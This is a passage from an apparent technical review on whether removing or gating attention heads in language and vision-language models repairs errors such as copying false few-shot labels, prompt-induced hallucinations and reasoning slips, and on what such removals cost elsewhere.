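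An engineer who sees no improvement may conclude that other heads also contribute to the error and remove more of them. The best-studied example of what can happen next comes from GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads known as name movers copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three shifts the margin by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

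Tests on the intact model are poor at finding these backups. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in such tests. Their method measures the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

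Other heads can compensate for a missing one, so deleting several heads is risky even if each looks harmless on its own. The first removals use up the redundancy, and a later one then does much more damage than it did when tested alone. This may also explain why Michel and colleagues could remove most heads individually with little loss but saw performance fall sharply once many were gone. Rushing and Nanda note that some backup heads also copy names on ordinary text in the intact model.

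### Redirecting the subject heads in GPT-2

Some 2026 experiments found weak effects from heads that looked responsible for a behaviour. In one, Timkey and Linzen redirected four GPT-2 subject heads to a distractor noun. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is" and compared a continuation that suits the flower ("blooming") with one that suits the bed ("made").

The intact model averaged 0.94 on a scale where 1 means that it predicts as if the subject were the only noun, and 0 as if the distractor were. With all four heads redirected, it averaged 0.72, still closer to the subject than to the distractor.

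The subject heads may not matter more than other heads. When Timkey and Linzen redirected four random heads instead, the effect on the two continuations was larger in 12% of their statistical simulations, too often to rule out chance. On a second measure, based on the model's predictions for every possible next word, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations, which suggests that the subject heads do matter more.

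One proposed explanation is redundancy. All four heads are in the first seven of GPT-2's twelve layers, so heads in later layers can still retrieve information about the subject. Another is that the four heads may have mattered more earlier in training and kept their attention pattern after other components took over their function. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either would make the attention pattern a bad guide to the effect of deleting the heads.

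### Removing text-reading heads from an X-ray model

The second experiment used a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Hospitals often stamp text in the corner of a chest X-ray, and a classifier can learn to rely on that text instead of the lungs. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a head that attended strongly to the corner with the text in 123 of 200 X-rays. When they painted over the text, the head attended more to the lungs.

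They then zeroed this head in a version of the model trained to diagnose X-rays. The model's prediction changed on 4.9% of the 123 marked images and 5.2% of the other 77. Zeroing two more heads raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. If the model relied on the text through these three heads, removing them should have affected the marked images more. The difference between the two groups was far from statistically significant (p = 0.532).

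Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components also carry the text signal. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations. They showed that the text changes where the head attends, but not that it changes the diagnosis, so the classifier may barely use the text. They picked the two extra heads because their attention was narrowly focused, which is weak evidence that those heads process the text. The percentages count changed predictions, some of which may have been corrections. The result does establish that removing three suspicious-looking heads changed predictions on ordinary images at least as often as on images with the suspected problem.

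### A head's role depends on the other heads

In both experiments, the researchers chose heads based on where those heads attend. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead let an optimiser choose among all the heads at once. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, kept the model's weights fixed, and trained the gates to make the correct text as likely as possible.

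A gate may end up open because the head helps or because the head makes no difference. To tell these apart, the gates were trained twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close. A head is helpful if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and harmful if its gate closes under pressure to open. If the gate follows the pressure both times, the head is irrelevant.

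They repeated the whole procedure ten times with different random seeds. These are the shares of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for helpfulness or harmfulness:

| Task | Helpful in all ten runs | Helpful in at least one | Harmful in all ten runs | Harmful in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
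| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

Almost no head was harmful every time, although more than half were harmful at least once on syntax. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several overlapping groups of heads that can each do the task, and that a head may help or interfere depending on which others are active. Li and colleagues' toy model also shows this dependence, since its second head supports the prompt's answer only while the first is present.

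Some of the variation may be noise in the training of the gates, and "at least one run in ten" is a lenient standard. Still, the harmful label is a weak reason to delete a head. The researchers confirmed that switching off harmful heads improved the score, but they kept the other gates at their trained values. Deleting one such head from the intact model is a different intervention and might not help.

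The same method also produced evidence that some abilities are separable. Nam and colleagues trained one set of gates to disable a model's ability to infer tasks from examples while preserving its ability to follow instructions, and another set to do the reverse. They tested each set on a task they had left out of training. When the task was forming plurals, disabling instructions cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to zero, but accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%. Disabling examples was much less selective, since it also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

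### What pruning does to the heads that remain

Self-repair limits the damage from removing one head, but when many components are removed, the remaining ones can start to behave incorrectly. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned 30%, 50% or 70% of GPT-2 small's heads or MLP neurons, without further training. They tested the pruned models on the name-copying task, where guessing randomly between the two names gives 50% accuracy. They also measured the models' perplexity on simple stories; lower perplexity means better text prediction.

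| Pruned (30%) | Average margin | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.94 | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| Heads with the smallest weights | 0.20 | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| Random heads | −0.71 | 36.4% | 140.1 |
| Neurons with the smallest weights | −2.48 | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| Random neurons | −0.90 | 35.6% | 102.1 |

Pruning the heads with the smallest weights removed many of the name-copying heads, or name movers, and left the model roughly guessing. Pruning heads at random was worse because it left some name movers in place but removed earlier heads that help them find the right name, so the surviving name movers favoured the wrong name on average.

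Neuron pruning had the strongest effect of this kind. All 26 heads known to take part in the task were still there, but one of the main name movers now gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. The model went from nearly always right to usually wrong. Checking only that the heads were still present would not have revealed the problem, and this model had lower (better) perplexity than the one with randomly pruned heads.

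Faumi and Sumanathilaka think the missing neurons supplied information about names and positions that the heads used to choose where to attend. They did not test this directly, and their paper is inconsistent about whether the pruning removed the neurons with the smallest or the largest weights. A perplexity of 74.6 also means the model became much worse at predicting text in general. The study covers one small model.

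They also report that attention spreads out when many heads are pruned. With 70% of heads pruned, average attention entropy, a measure of this spread, rose from 2.01 to about 3.5, and the share of attention on the first token fell from 42% to between 10% and 15%. But these averages include the pruned heads, and a head with zeroed weights necessarily spreads its attention evenly. If the surviving 30% of heads had not changed, they alone would bring the average first-token share to about 13% (0.3 × 42%). The drop is therefore mostly what one would expect from including pruned heads in the average, and it is weak evidence of any change in the surviving ones. The name movers that switched to the wrong name are much better evidence of harm to surviving components.

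### Which heads are safe to remove

Attention to the first token helps identify heads that can be removed with little harm. A head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to copy, and many such heads attend mostly to the first token, which marks the start of the text. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from three models. Removing the heads that attended most to this token hardly affected scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Most of these heads were in the deeper layers.

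They then pruned the 12.5% of heads with the most attention on the marker:

| Model | Multiple-choice average | HumanEval (programming) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 34.8% → 34.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 75.0% → 54.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |

The multiple-choice scores barely changed, but Qwen lost almost two-thirds of its mathematics score. Larger models lost less, with Gemma-3-12B keeping 93% of its GSM8K score and Llama-3.1-8B 91%. Sok and colleagues measured where the heads attend on MMLU questions, and a head that is unused on those questions may be used when the model writes out a calculation.

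Heads that look redundant on one benchmark can matter for another function, and losing that function is occasionally desirable. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, zeroed 729 heads in GPT-2 XL that seemed redundant on a test of ordinary text. The model reproduced 91.5% fewer memorised passages from its training data, and its perplexity on that test improved slightly. Because Chowdhury used the same test to choose the heads, the improvement does not show that other abilities survived.

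These studies aimed to make models smaller or less prone to memorisation, not to correct a particular wrong answer. A head that causes a wrong answer must affect the prediction, so it is unlikely to be attending mostly to the first token for that input. The heads that are safest to delete are therefore mostly not the ones an engineer would want to delete to fix an error.

### Why generated text suffers more

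The gap between multiple-choice and mathematics scores has a more general cause. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its multiple-choice average rose from 69.3% to 69.8%, while its average on tasks that require written answers fell from 22.3% to 13.2%. Because the study removed whole layers, the size of the drop does not apply to single heads, but the reasons for it probably do.

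The softmax step, which converts logits into probabilities, can amplify the effect of a removal. He et al. found that pruning a layer changed the direction of the logit vector only slightly but often changed the probabilities a great deal. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible and a removal cuts the correct token's logit lead from 1.5 to 0.5. On a multiple-choice question, the model still picks the correct option because it has the higher score. If the model samples a token, the chance of the wrong one rises from 18% to 38%.

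The second reason is that each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so one wrong token can make the rest of the answer wrong. Hypothetically, if removing heads adds a 1% chance at each token of a mistake that ruins the answer, a one-token answer is almost unaffected, but a 200-token solution avoids such a mistake only 13% of the time. Many head-removal experiments score a single token, such as "is" or "are", so their breakage rates probably underestimate the damage to long answers.

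## Removing a fixed set of heads: what it repairs and what it costs

Researchers have corrected some errors by removing the same few heads on every prompt, with little loss elsewhere. In most of these errors, the model copies something false from its prompt that it would have answered correctly without. The measured loss depends on which correct answers the researchers checked.

### How to test a removal

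A careful test starts with two groups of prompts, one on which the model makes the error and one on which it answers correctly. The researcher ablates each head in turn, records how the margin changes in both groups, and picks a small set of heads whose removal helps with the errors and does little harm to the correct answers. The set then needs a test as a whole, because removals that help one at a time can cancel out, as Li and colleagues found in Gemma. Four comparisons matter at this stage:

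| Comparison | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|
| New errors of the same kind | The heads only seemed to help by chance |
| Matched correct answers | The removal disabled an ability that the model needs |
| Unrelated tasks | The heads had other jobs |
| An equal number of random heads from the same layers | Any damage of this size would have had the same effect |

The effect of removing a head has to be tested on new errors because a model has so many heads to choose from. Even if removing a head never had any real effect, the best-looking of 1,000 heads would score about three standard errors above zero by chance. The head that seemed to matter for Phi-4's sign errors lost its effect when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test.

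Matched correct answers are the most informative comparison and the easiest to set up incorrectly. If the error is copying a false statement, the matched prompt has the same format but contains a true statement that the model should use. Questions without any such statement are a weaker test, though PH3 failed even that test in Gemma.

The results should ideally include repair and breakage rates, but most studies report only accuracy before and after.

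Scoring heads on two quantities, with the same controls, also suits problems other than wrong answers. To make a model less biased, for example, one can measure how removing each head changes a bias score and a performance score, protect the heads that matter most for performance, and prune only among the rest.

### Five heads that copy false examples

Few-shot prompting gives a model a task by showing it several worked examples before the question. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied what happens when those examples are wrong. They swapped the labels in 14 text-classification datasets, such as film reviews and news articles. The swaps were consistent within each prompt, so every business article might be labelled "Sports". After 40 such examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, classified 37.4% of new texts correctly on average, compared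 with 65.5% after correctly labelled examples.

The damage happens late in the model. Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens after each layer and found that accuracy was similar with true and false examples until about layer 13, then diverged. With false examples, the answer at layer 16 was more accurate than the final answer on all but one dataset.

Zeroing every attention head after layer 16 raised accuracy with false examples to 47.6% and lowered accuracy with true ones by only 1.1 points. Zeroing the MLPs in those layers changed little. A similar removal in GPT-NeoX, a larger model, lowered accuracy with false examples from 45.2% to 44.4%.

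Halawi and colleagues looked for the heads responsible in GPT-J using a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. If the false examples label vegetables as "sport" and the question is about "beet", a copying head attends to the word "sport" after the earlier vegetables. They scored each head by its attention to labels that follow items of the same class, minus its attention to other labels.

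They called the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, false induction heads. On the toy task, these heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, this difference averaged −0.04.

Zeroing the five heads closed an average of 38% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples across the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy with true examples by 1.3 points. The heads were selected using only the toy task, so none of the 14 datasets influenced the choice. The result is therefore good evidence that the same heads copy labels in many kinds of text.

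However, the gap can shrink in two ways. Accuracy after false examples can rise, or accuracy after true examples can fall. Combining the reported changes with the original accuracies separates the two:

| Dataset | After true examples | After false examples | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 86.7% → 92.6% | 33.6% → 68.5% | 55% |
| Financial Phrasebank (business news) | 75.4% → 77.7% | 35.2% → 50.7% | 33% |
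| Poem Sentiment | 61.9% → 63.5% | 33.4% → 43.8% | 31% |
| SICK (does one sentence follow from another?) | 62.8% → 59.1% | 26.1% → 28.1% | 15% |
| TREC (types of question) | 48.7% → 42.8% | 14.6% → 14.8% | 18% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 57.9% → 52.2% | 49.7% → 49.1% | 62% |

The removal worked well on the three sentiment datasets. On MRPC it repaired nothing and closed most of the gap only by making the model worse after true examples. On TREC the result was nearly as bad. The model lost 5.9 points after true examples and gained 0.2 after false ones. At those rates, removing the heads would help overall only if false prompts outnumbered true ones by about 30 to 1.

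Closing a large percentage of a gap can also be a small improvement if the gap was small. On RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing the heads closed 95% of a gap of only 6.2 points.

On SST-2, removing five random heads as a control raised accuracy after true examples by 5.5 points, almost as much as removing the chosen heads, so that improvement was unrelated to copying. But the random removal slightly widened the gap, so the large gain after false examples seems specific to the chosen heads.

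Removing the heads helped less when only half of the examples were false, which is probably closer to ordinary use. It then closed 15% of the gap on average and widened the gap on five of the 14 datasets.

These accuracies also do not directly measure the answers a user would see. For tasks with two labels, Halawi and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the right label's probability exceeded its median across the dataset. This corrects for a model's general preference for one label, but it leaves unknown how often removing the heads repairs or breaks the model's actual answers.

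### Why true examples mostly did no harm

Removing five heads that copy labels did little harm when the labels were true, probably because GPT-J could often classify the texts without copying. In the earlier notation, the heads' contribution $h$ is negative after false examples and positive after true ones, but the rest of the model gives a positive margin $r$ in both cases. Removing the heads then repairs the errors, while the correct answers stay correct with a smaller margin.

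A variation on SST-2 fits this explanation. Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which mean nothing until the examples define them. After examples with false labels, answers read from the model's middle layers were better than chance with the ordinary labels but not with A and B, where the model had only the examples to show which label meant what.

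If so, removing copying heads should be very damaging when the examples are the model's only source of information. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) provides evidence for this. It studies induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. For example, after "vintage cars ... vintage", an induction head makes "cars" more likely to come next.

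They identified these heads by feeding the model a sequence of random tokens repeated four times and measuring how much each head attended to the token that followed the current token in an earlier repetition. Then they replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages. In the tests below, Llama-3-8B had to infer from ten examples whether an item belonged in the group "Foo" or "Bar". Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

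| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating letters (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursive letters (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Word pairs (a fruit, then an animal) | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

One per cent of Llama's heads is about ten. The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so general damage to those layers cannot explain the difference.

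Induction heads also mattered on ordinary classification tasks. On the task of judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of heads, all induction heads, cut the benefit of having ten examples by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On SST-2 the cut was 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. In hate speech detection, however, induction heads mattered no more than random ones.

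In a further test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones. Doing this to 1% of Llama's heads reduced accuracy on repeating letters to 65.3%, almost as large a drop as removing the heads caused. So these tasks depend on the copying itself, and an intervention that stopped a head from copying without affecting its other jobs would still cause most of the loss in accuracy.

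The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different models and scored heads differently. One scored heads by their attention to labels of the same class, and the other by their attention in repeated random text. It isn't known how much the two sets of heads would overlap in one model. But a model needs some way to learn from true examples, and if it uses the same heads to learn from false ones, removing those heads can be harmless only where the model could have answered correctly without examples.

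### When the false examples are the task

Sometimes the examples look false because the user wants the model to do something unusual. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3. A model answers 7 if it picks up the pattern and 6 if it ignores it.

With 16 examples, Google's Gemma-2 9B followed the pattern 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues traced this to six heads that carry a "+1" operation from the examples to the question. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt containing ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer 100% of the time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

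Removing these heads would fix every error for a user who had made mistakes in the examples, but it would break every correct answer for a user who wanted to define a new operation. Whether the removal is a good idea depends on which kind of user is more common, and no test on these prompts can show that, because both kinds of user write identical prompts.

The six heads also contribute to more practical tasks. When Ye and colleagues made the same replacement in other tasks, it reduced the model's ability to shift letters in a Caesar cipher and to add numbers in base 8. Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, so 13+35 is 50 instead of 48. Gemma seems to compute the ordinary sum first and then use these heads to adjust it, usually without success. The table gives the results for 100 prompts of each kind:

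| Example in base 8 | What the ordinary sum needs | Correct, intact model | Correct, six heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60+16=76 | No change | 93 | 100 |
| 13+35=50 | Both digits changed | 16 | 0 |
| 25+16=43 | Last digit changed | 14 | 0 |

The replacement repaired seven errors and broke 30 correct answers. It broke every answer that relied on an adjustment, leaving the model doing ordinary addition.

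Ye and colleagues warn that zeroing false induction heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities in the same way. This prediction is plausible, but they did not test it on the five GPT-J heads. Their replacement also supplies the heads' normal output for ordinary addition, which a deletion would not, so deleting the heads could do other damage as well.

### Heads that favour any word in the prompt

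A prompt can also mislead a model without containing a false example. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models give a higher score to any token that has appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. For instance, after seeing the word "Promotion", a model is more likely to describe the inside of a mango as "Promotion", although "orange" remains far more likely. False statements in the prompt had a stronger effect than true ones.

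To find the heads behind this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, they jointly trained an on/off switch for every head, much like the gates Nam and colleagues used. The training rewarded settings that raised the correct token's logit relative to the distracting token's, and penalised turning off more heads.

For questions about capital cities, the method turned off 36 of 1,024 heads. On test questions it had not seen, the effect was almost as if the distraction were absent:

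| | No distraction, intact | Distraction, intact | Distraction, 36 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct city | 19.5 | 20.7 | 21.2 |
| Logit of the distracting city | 8.8 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Margin | 10.8 | 7.7 | 13.2 |
| Average rank of the distracting city | 1,757 | 38 | 1,290 |

However, the correct city had an average rank of 1.00 in every condition. The distraction had reduced the margin without changing the answers, so there were no errors for the removal to repair. Results for other kinds of fact may be more useful. For the inside colours of fruit, removing 56 heads raised the average margin under distraction from 0.97 to 11.16. The initial average was so low that some of the answers before the removal were probably wrong.

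Removing the 36 capital-city heads had little effect on three other few-shot tasks. Accuracy stayed at 100% on arithmetic and fell by 0.2 to 3 points on spelling correction and translation. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's three most likely tokens.

The changes on other factual questions were too large to call negligible, as the paper does. By the same measure, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 83.0% on questions about which continent a landmark is on, and rose from 38% to 84% on questions about the outside colours of fruit. The main results include no comparison with removing random heads, so it is hard to say how much of this is specific to entrainment.

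Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each of 15 kinds of fact. The sets range from 30 to 110 heads, with some overlap. A permanent repair would have to combine these sets, and the side effects are unknown.

A distracting statement can also help a model answer correctly. Llama completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but switched to "Spanish" when a sentence about the language of Russia came first. A prompt that contains the answer itself would be a stronger test, because a head that promotes words from the prompt would then promote the right one, but the main results do not cover that case.

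### Heads that copy a false count

The most complete set of checks comes from work on models that read both text and images. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when a user asks such a model to describe four water lilies in a picture of three, it often describes four, even if it counts three correctly when asked how many there are.

In three models with about 7 billion parameters, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average and measured how often the answer switched from the prompt's number to the true one. They then did the same to the three or ten heads that had produced the most switches, all at once. As a control, they removed random heads from the same layers.

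| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Gives the prompt's false number | 42.6% → 1.4% | 56.5% → 3.2% | 64.1% → 10.2% |
| The same, random heads removed | 42.6% → 37.8% | 56.5% → 54.6% | 64.1% → 58.3% |
| Gives the true number | 45.7% → 77.8% | 37.7% → 70.7% | 30.5% → 70.9% |
| Counts correctly when simply asked | 76.9% → 81.2% | 78.5% → 79.3% | 80.3% → 79.4% |
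| Repeats a true sentence on request | 100% → 100% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 99% |
| MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding | 50.5 → 50.7 | 43.9 → 42.8 | 46.5 → 44.8 |

The repetition test is a good matched control because it checks whether the models can still copy from the prompt when they should, and they mostly can. The general scores fell by less than two points at worst, and scores on questions about whether an object is present changed by at most one point.

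Not every avoided error became a correct answer. In LLaVA-OneVision, the share of false numbers fell by 41 points, but the share of true numbers rose by only 32. The rest of the answers gave another number or none.

Removing the same heads also made models less likely to accept a false colour that the prompt gave an object. The share of responses that accepted the false colour fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Since the heads were selected using only counting questions, this is stronger evidence than more counting questions would provide. But some models avoided the error by saying less. After the removal, 16% of LLaVA-OneVision's responses did not mention a colour.

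Removing the heads also changed the models' style. Janus-Pro wrote the number as a digit, as the prompt did, in 44% of its responses before the removal and 3% after. This change is harmless in a caption, but it might cause problems for a program that expects a particular format.

Many of the chosen heads are in the first layer, and Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision have the same top two heads. Both models are built on the same language model, Qwen2, so these heads probably learned to pass on words from the prompt before either model could process images.

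### Changing chosen heads without removing them

Several methods find heads by ablation but then leave them in place. Their results do not show what removing the heads would do.

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) tried to stop LLaVA-1.5-7B from mentioning objects that are not in an image. They looked for heads that attend less to the image around mentions of invented objects, ablated these candidates one at a time, and selected the 32 whose removal most affected the probability of the invented words.

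They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changed only these heads' query, key and value matrices. The training rewarded captions written by people over the model's own captions with invented objects. They also added a controller that checks what share of the 32 heads' attention goes to the image. When this share $g$ is below 0.08, the controller adds

$$10\,(g - 0.08)$$

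to the logit of every word for an object. The largest possible penalty is therefore 0.8, which cuts the odds of an object word relative to other words by about half.

On 400 new images, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 37% to 23%. The captions also became less informative. Their average length fell from 61 words to 30, and they mentioned 70% of the real objects, down from 78%. Human captions in the training data are short, so the adapter had learned to produce shorter captions as well as more accurate ones.

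Shorter captions have fewer opportunities for errors, which makes the improvement hard to judge. Sandhu and colleagues also ran both versions with fixed limits on length, and two of those runs produced captions of roughly similar length:

| | Average length | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, limit of 64 tokens | 49.5 words | 28.0% | 10.7% |
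| Adapter and controller, limit of 128 tokens | 43.7 words | 21.5% | 9.2% |

The benefit remains but is about half as large as in the headline comparison, and the altered model's captions are still six words shorter. This comparison is rough because the limit cuts off some of the original model's captions.

The choice of heads mattered. On a separate set of 200 images, an adapter trained the same way on 32 random heads from the same layers left 40% of captions with an invented object, no better than the original model, while the adapter on the chosen heads left 10%. On the 400 main images, the same kind of adapter left 26.5%, so its effect varies a lot between samples.

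In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar heads in LLaVA by erasing heads one at a time. The 20 heads that most increased the probability of invented objects gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image. For the 20 least involved heads, the ratio was 1.5. The first group's attention patterns were also closer than the second group's to those of Vicuna, the language model LLaVA is based on.

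Sun and colleagues keep these heads but shift some of their attention from text to the image while the model writes. They report up to 35.1% fewer hallucinations and up to 15.9% better general performance. This is a sensible choice if the heads still do the language work they did in Vicuna. Deleting a head that attends too little to the image would also remove the useful information it could carry once its attention changed.

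### Which errors were cheap to remove

Removing heads without replacing them did the least damage in the counting study and on the sentiment datasets. The next table compares the checks run on each intervention that removed or replaced heads.

| Study | Effect on the error | Cases where copying is right | Other tasks | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* | False numbers down by 41 to 54 points | Down by 0 to 4 points | Little change | Small effect |
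| Halawi and colleagues | 38% of the accuracy gap closed | Down by 1.3 points on average, 5.9 on TREC | Only text classification | Small effect |
| Niu and colleagues | Margin on capitals up from 7.7 to 13.2 | Down by 0 to 3 points on few-shot tasks | Mixed results on other facts | No comparison in the main results |
| Ye and colleagues | Unusual sums down from 86% to 0% | Cipher and base-8 addition worse | Only related tasks | Little effect |

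Verbatim memorisation may be another error that removing heads can reduce with little damage to correct answers. Chowdhury greatly reduced it in GPT-2 XL this way, but the model didn't have to replace the memorised text with a correct answer, because any other continuation counted as a success. A matched test would use text that the model ought to reproduce exactly, such as a famous quotation or the standard wording of a software licence.

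In the successful cases, the model could usually get the right answer from another source. It could count the water lilies in the image, or judge a film review without seeing examples. Removing the copying heads let the model rely on that source instead. When the prompt was the only source, as with "Foo" and "Bar", removing copying heads left the model close to guessing.

The most important gap in the evidence concerns answers the model would get wrong alone but gets right by copying from the prompt. These answers are the most at risk when heads are removed, but the counting study excluded them from its main test by keeping only images the model could already count. An informative experiment would use images the model miscounts, state the correct number in the prompt, and measure how often the model still gives that number after the heads are removed. A similar test for capital cities would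 ask about obscure places whose capitals the model does not know, with the answer stated in the prompt.

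## Removing a head only on the inputs where it misleads

Removing a head permanently puts every correct answer that depends on it at risk. The alternative is to switch the head off only on inputs where it would mislead the model. This preserves the head's other functions, but it requires a detector that recognises errors as they happen.

### How good the detector has to be

Suppose the detector triggers the removal on a share $d$ of the errors and a share $f$ of the right answers. As before, $p$ is the error rate, $R$ the repair rate and $B$ the breakage rate. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to which answers the removal would flip, accuracy rises when

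$$\frac{f}{d} < \frac{pR}{(1-p)B}$$

In the first worked example, one head caused all 100 errors but was also needed for 300 of the 900 right answers, so the limit is 1/3. Removing the head when the detector fires raises accuracy if the detector is more than three times as likely to fire on an error as on a right answer. A detector that catches 60% of the errors and fires on 5% of the right answers would fix 60 errors and break 15 right answers, raising accuracy from 90% to 94.5%. Removing the head on every input lowered accuracy to 70%.

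Real detectors may do worse than this. Many of them flag inputs where the model is uncertain. If the model's answer to such an input is right, it has a small margin, so removing the head can easily make it wrong.

### Where long chains of reasoning go wrong

The most detailed test of this idea concerns long chains of reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, gave four models problems that require the same simple skill many times over. (This is a different team from the one that developed JuICE.) The models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The seven tasks were:

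- tracking a coin through a list of people who flip it or leave it alone
- multiplying a three-digit number by a longer one
- joining the last letters of several words
- adding and subtracting a long list of numbers
- counting fruit
- working out the result of a short Python program that tracks folder depth
- doing the same for a program that counts students doing homework

Accuracy fell as the problems got longer, although they required the same skill. Li and colleagues sorted the mistakes into five to nine types per task and found that one or two types usually accounted for most of them. With 50 coin events, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's errors were wrong names, such as "Alexander" instead of "Matthew". In multiplication, 96.3% came from using the wrong digit or shifting an intermediate result by the wrong number of places. When the model joined letters, the main type accounted for only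 52.1%. These main types became more common in longer problems, while the other types changed little.

Errors are rare at any single step. Qwen2.5 solved 48.3% of the 50-step coin problems, which implies an error rate of about 1.5% per step if every step carries the same independent risk. By the break-even rule, even if permanently removing a head fixed all of these errors, it would have to break fewer than about 1.5% of the correct steps to improve accuracy.

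### Heads that process and heads that write

To find the heads involved, Li and colleagues compared ten right and ten wrong predictions at the position where Qwen2.5 writes a name in the coin problem. They distinguish two kinds of head.

Answer-writing heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, add information about the answer to the residual stream. Li and colleagues found them by subtracting each head's output just after its layer and measuring how much the predicted token's probability fell under the logit lens. Six of the top ten heads were the same for right and wrong predictions, whereas two random sets of ten from Qwen2.5's 784 heads would share only 0.13 heads on average.

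Two of these heads promoted both candidate names. When the model predicted the wrong name, that name ranked 2.47 on average among the tokens these heads promoted, and the right name ranked 4.33. Deleting either head would therefore weaken support for both names.

Processing heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, prepare the information that answer-writing heads use. Li and colleagues looked for them by zeroing each head at every token and measuring how much the probability of the model's prediction fell. They call a head an erroneous processing head if zeroing it lowers the probability of wrong predictions, and a correct processing head if zeroing it lowers the probability of right ones. They report that the two groups are "almost entirely disjoint".

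However, Li and colleagues first set aside ten "basic heads" that both kinds of prediction depend on. Each original list contained roughly 2% of the heads, or about 16, so the two lists probably shared at least half their heads, much like the answer-writing heads. The comparison also used only 20 predictions, although Li and colleagues say that other sample sizes gave similar results. A head outside the top 2% can still contribute to right answers.

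The effects of removing these heads are better evidence. Zeroing any one of four erroneous processing heads raised the right name's probability by about 0.6 on average across the ten errors. Li and colleagues then tested single removals on 100 new errors and 300 new correct predictions from the coin and multiplication tasks. They report that the removals corrected errors and preserved the correct predictions, but they show distributions of probabilities instead of how often removals fixed errors or broke correct answers.

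### A head can be harmful in one task and essential in another

The separation between basic heads and misleading ones seems to hold only within a task. In the coin problem, head 11 in layer 3 is one of the basic heads, and removing it reduces the probability of the model's prediction to nearly zero. In multiplication, Li and colleagues zeroed the same head to correct wrong digits.

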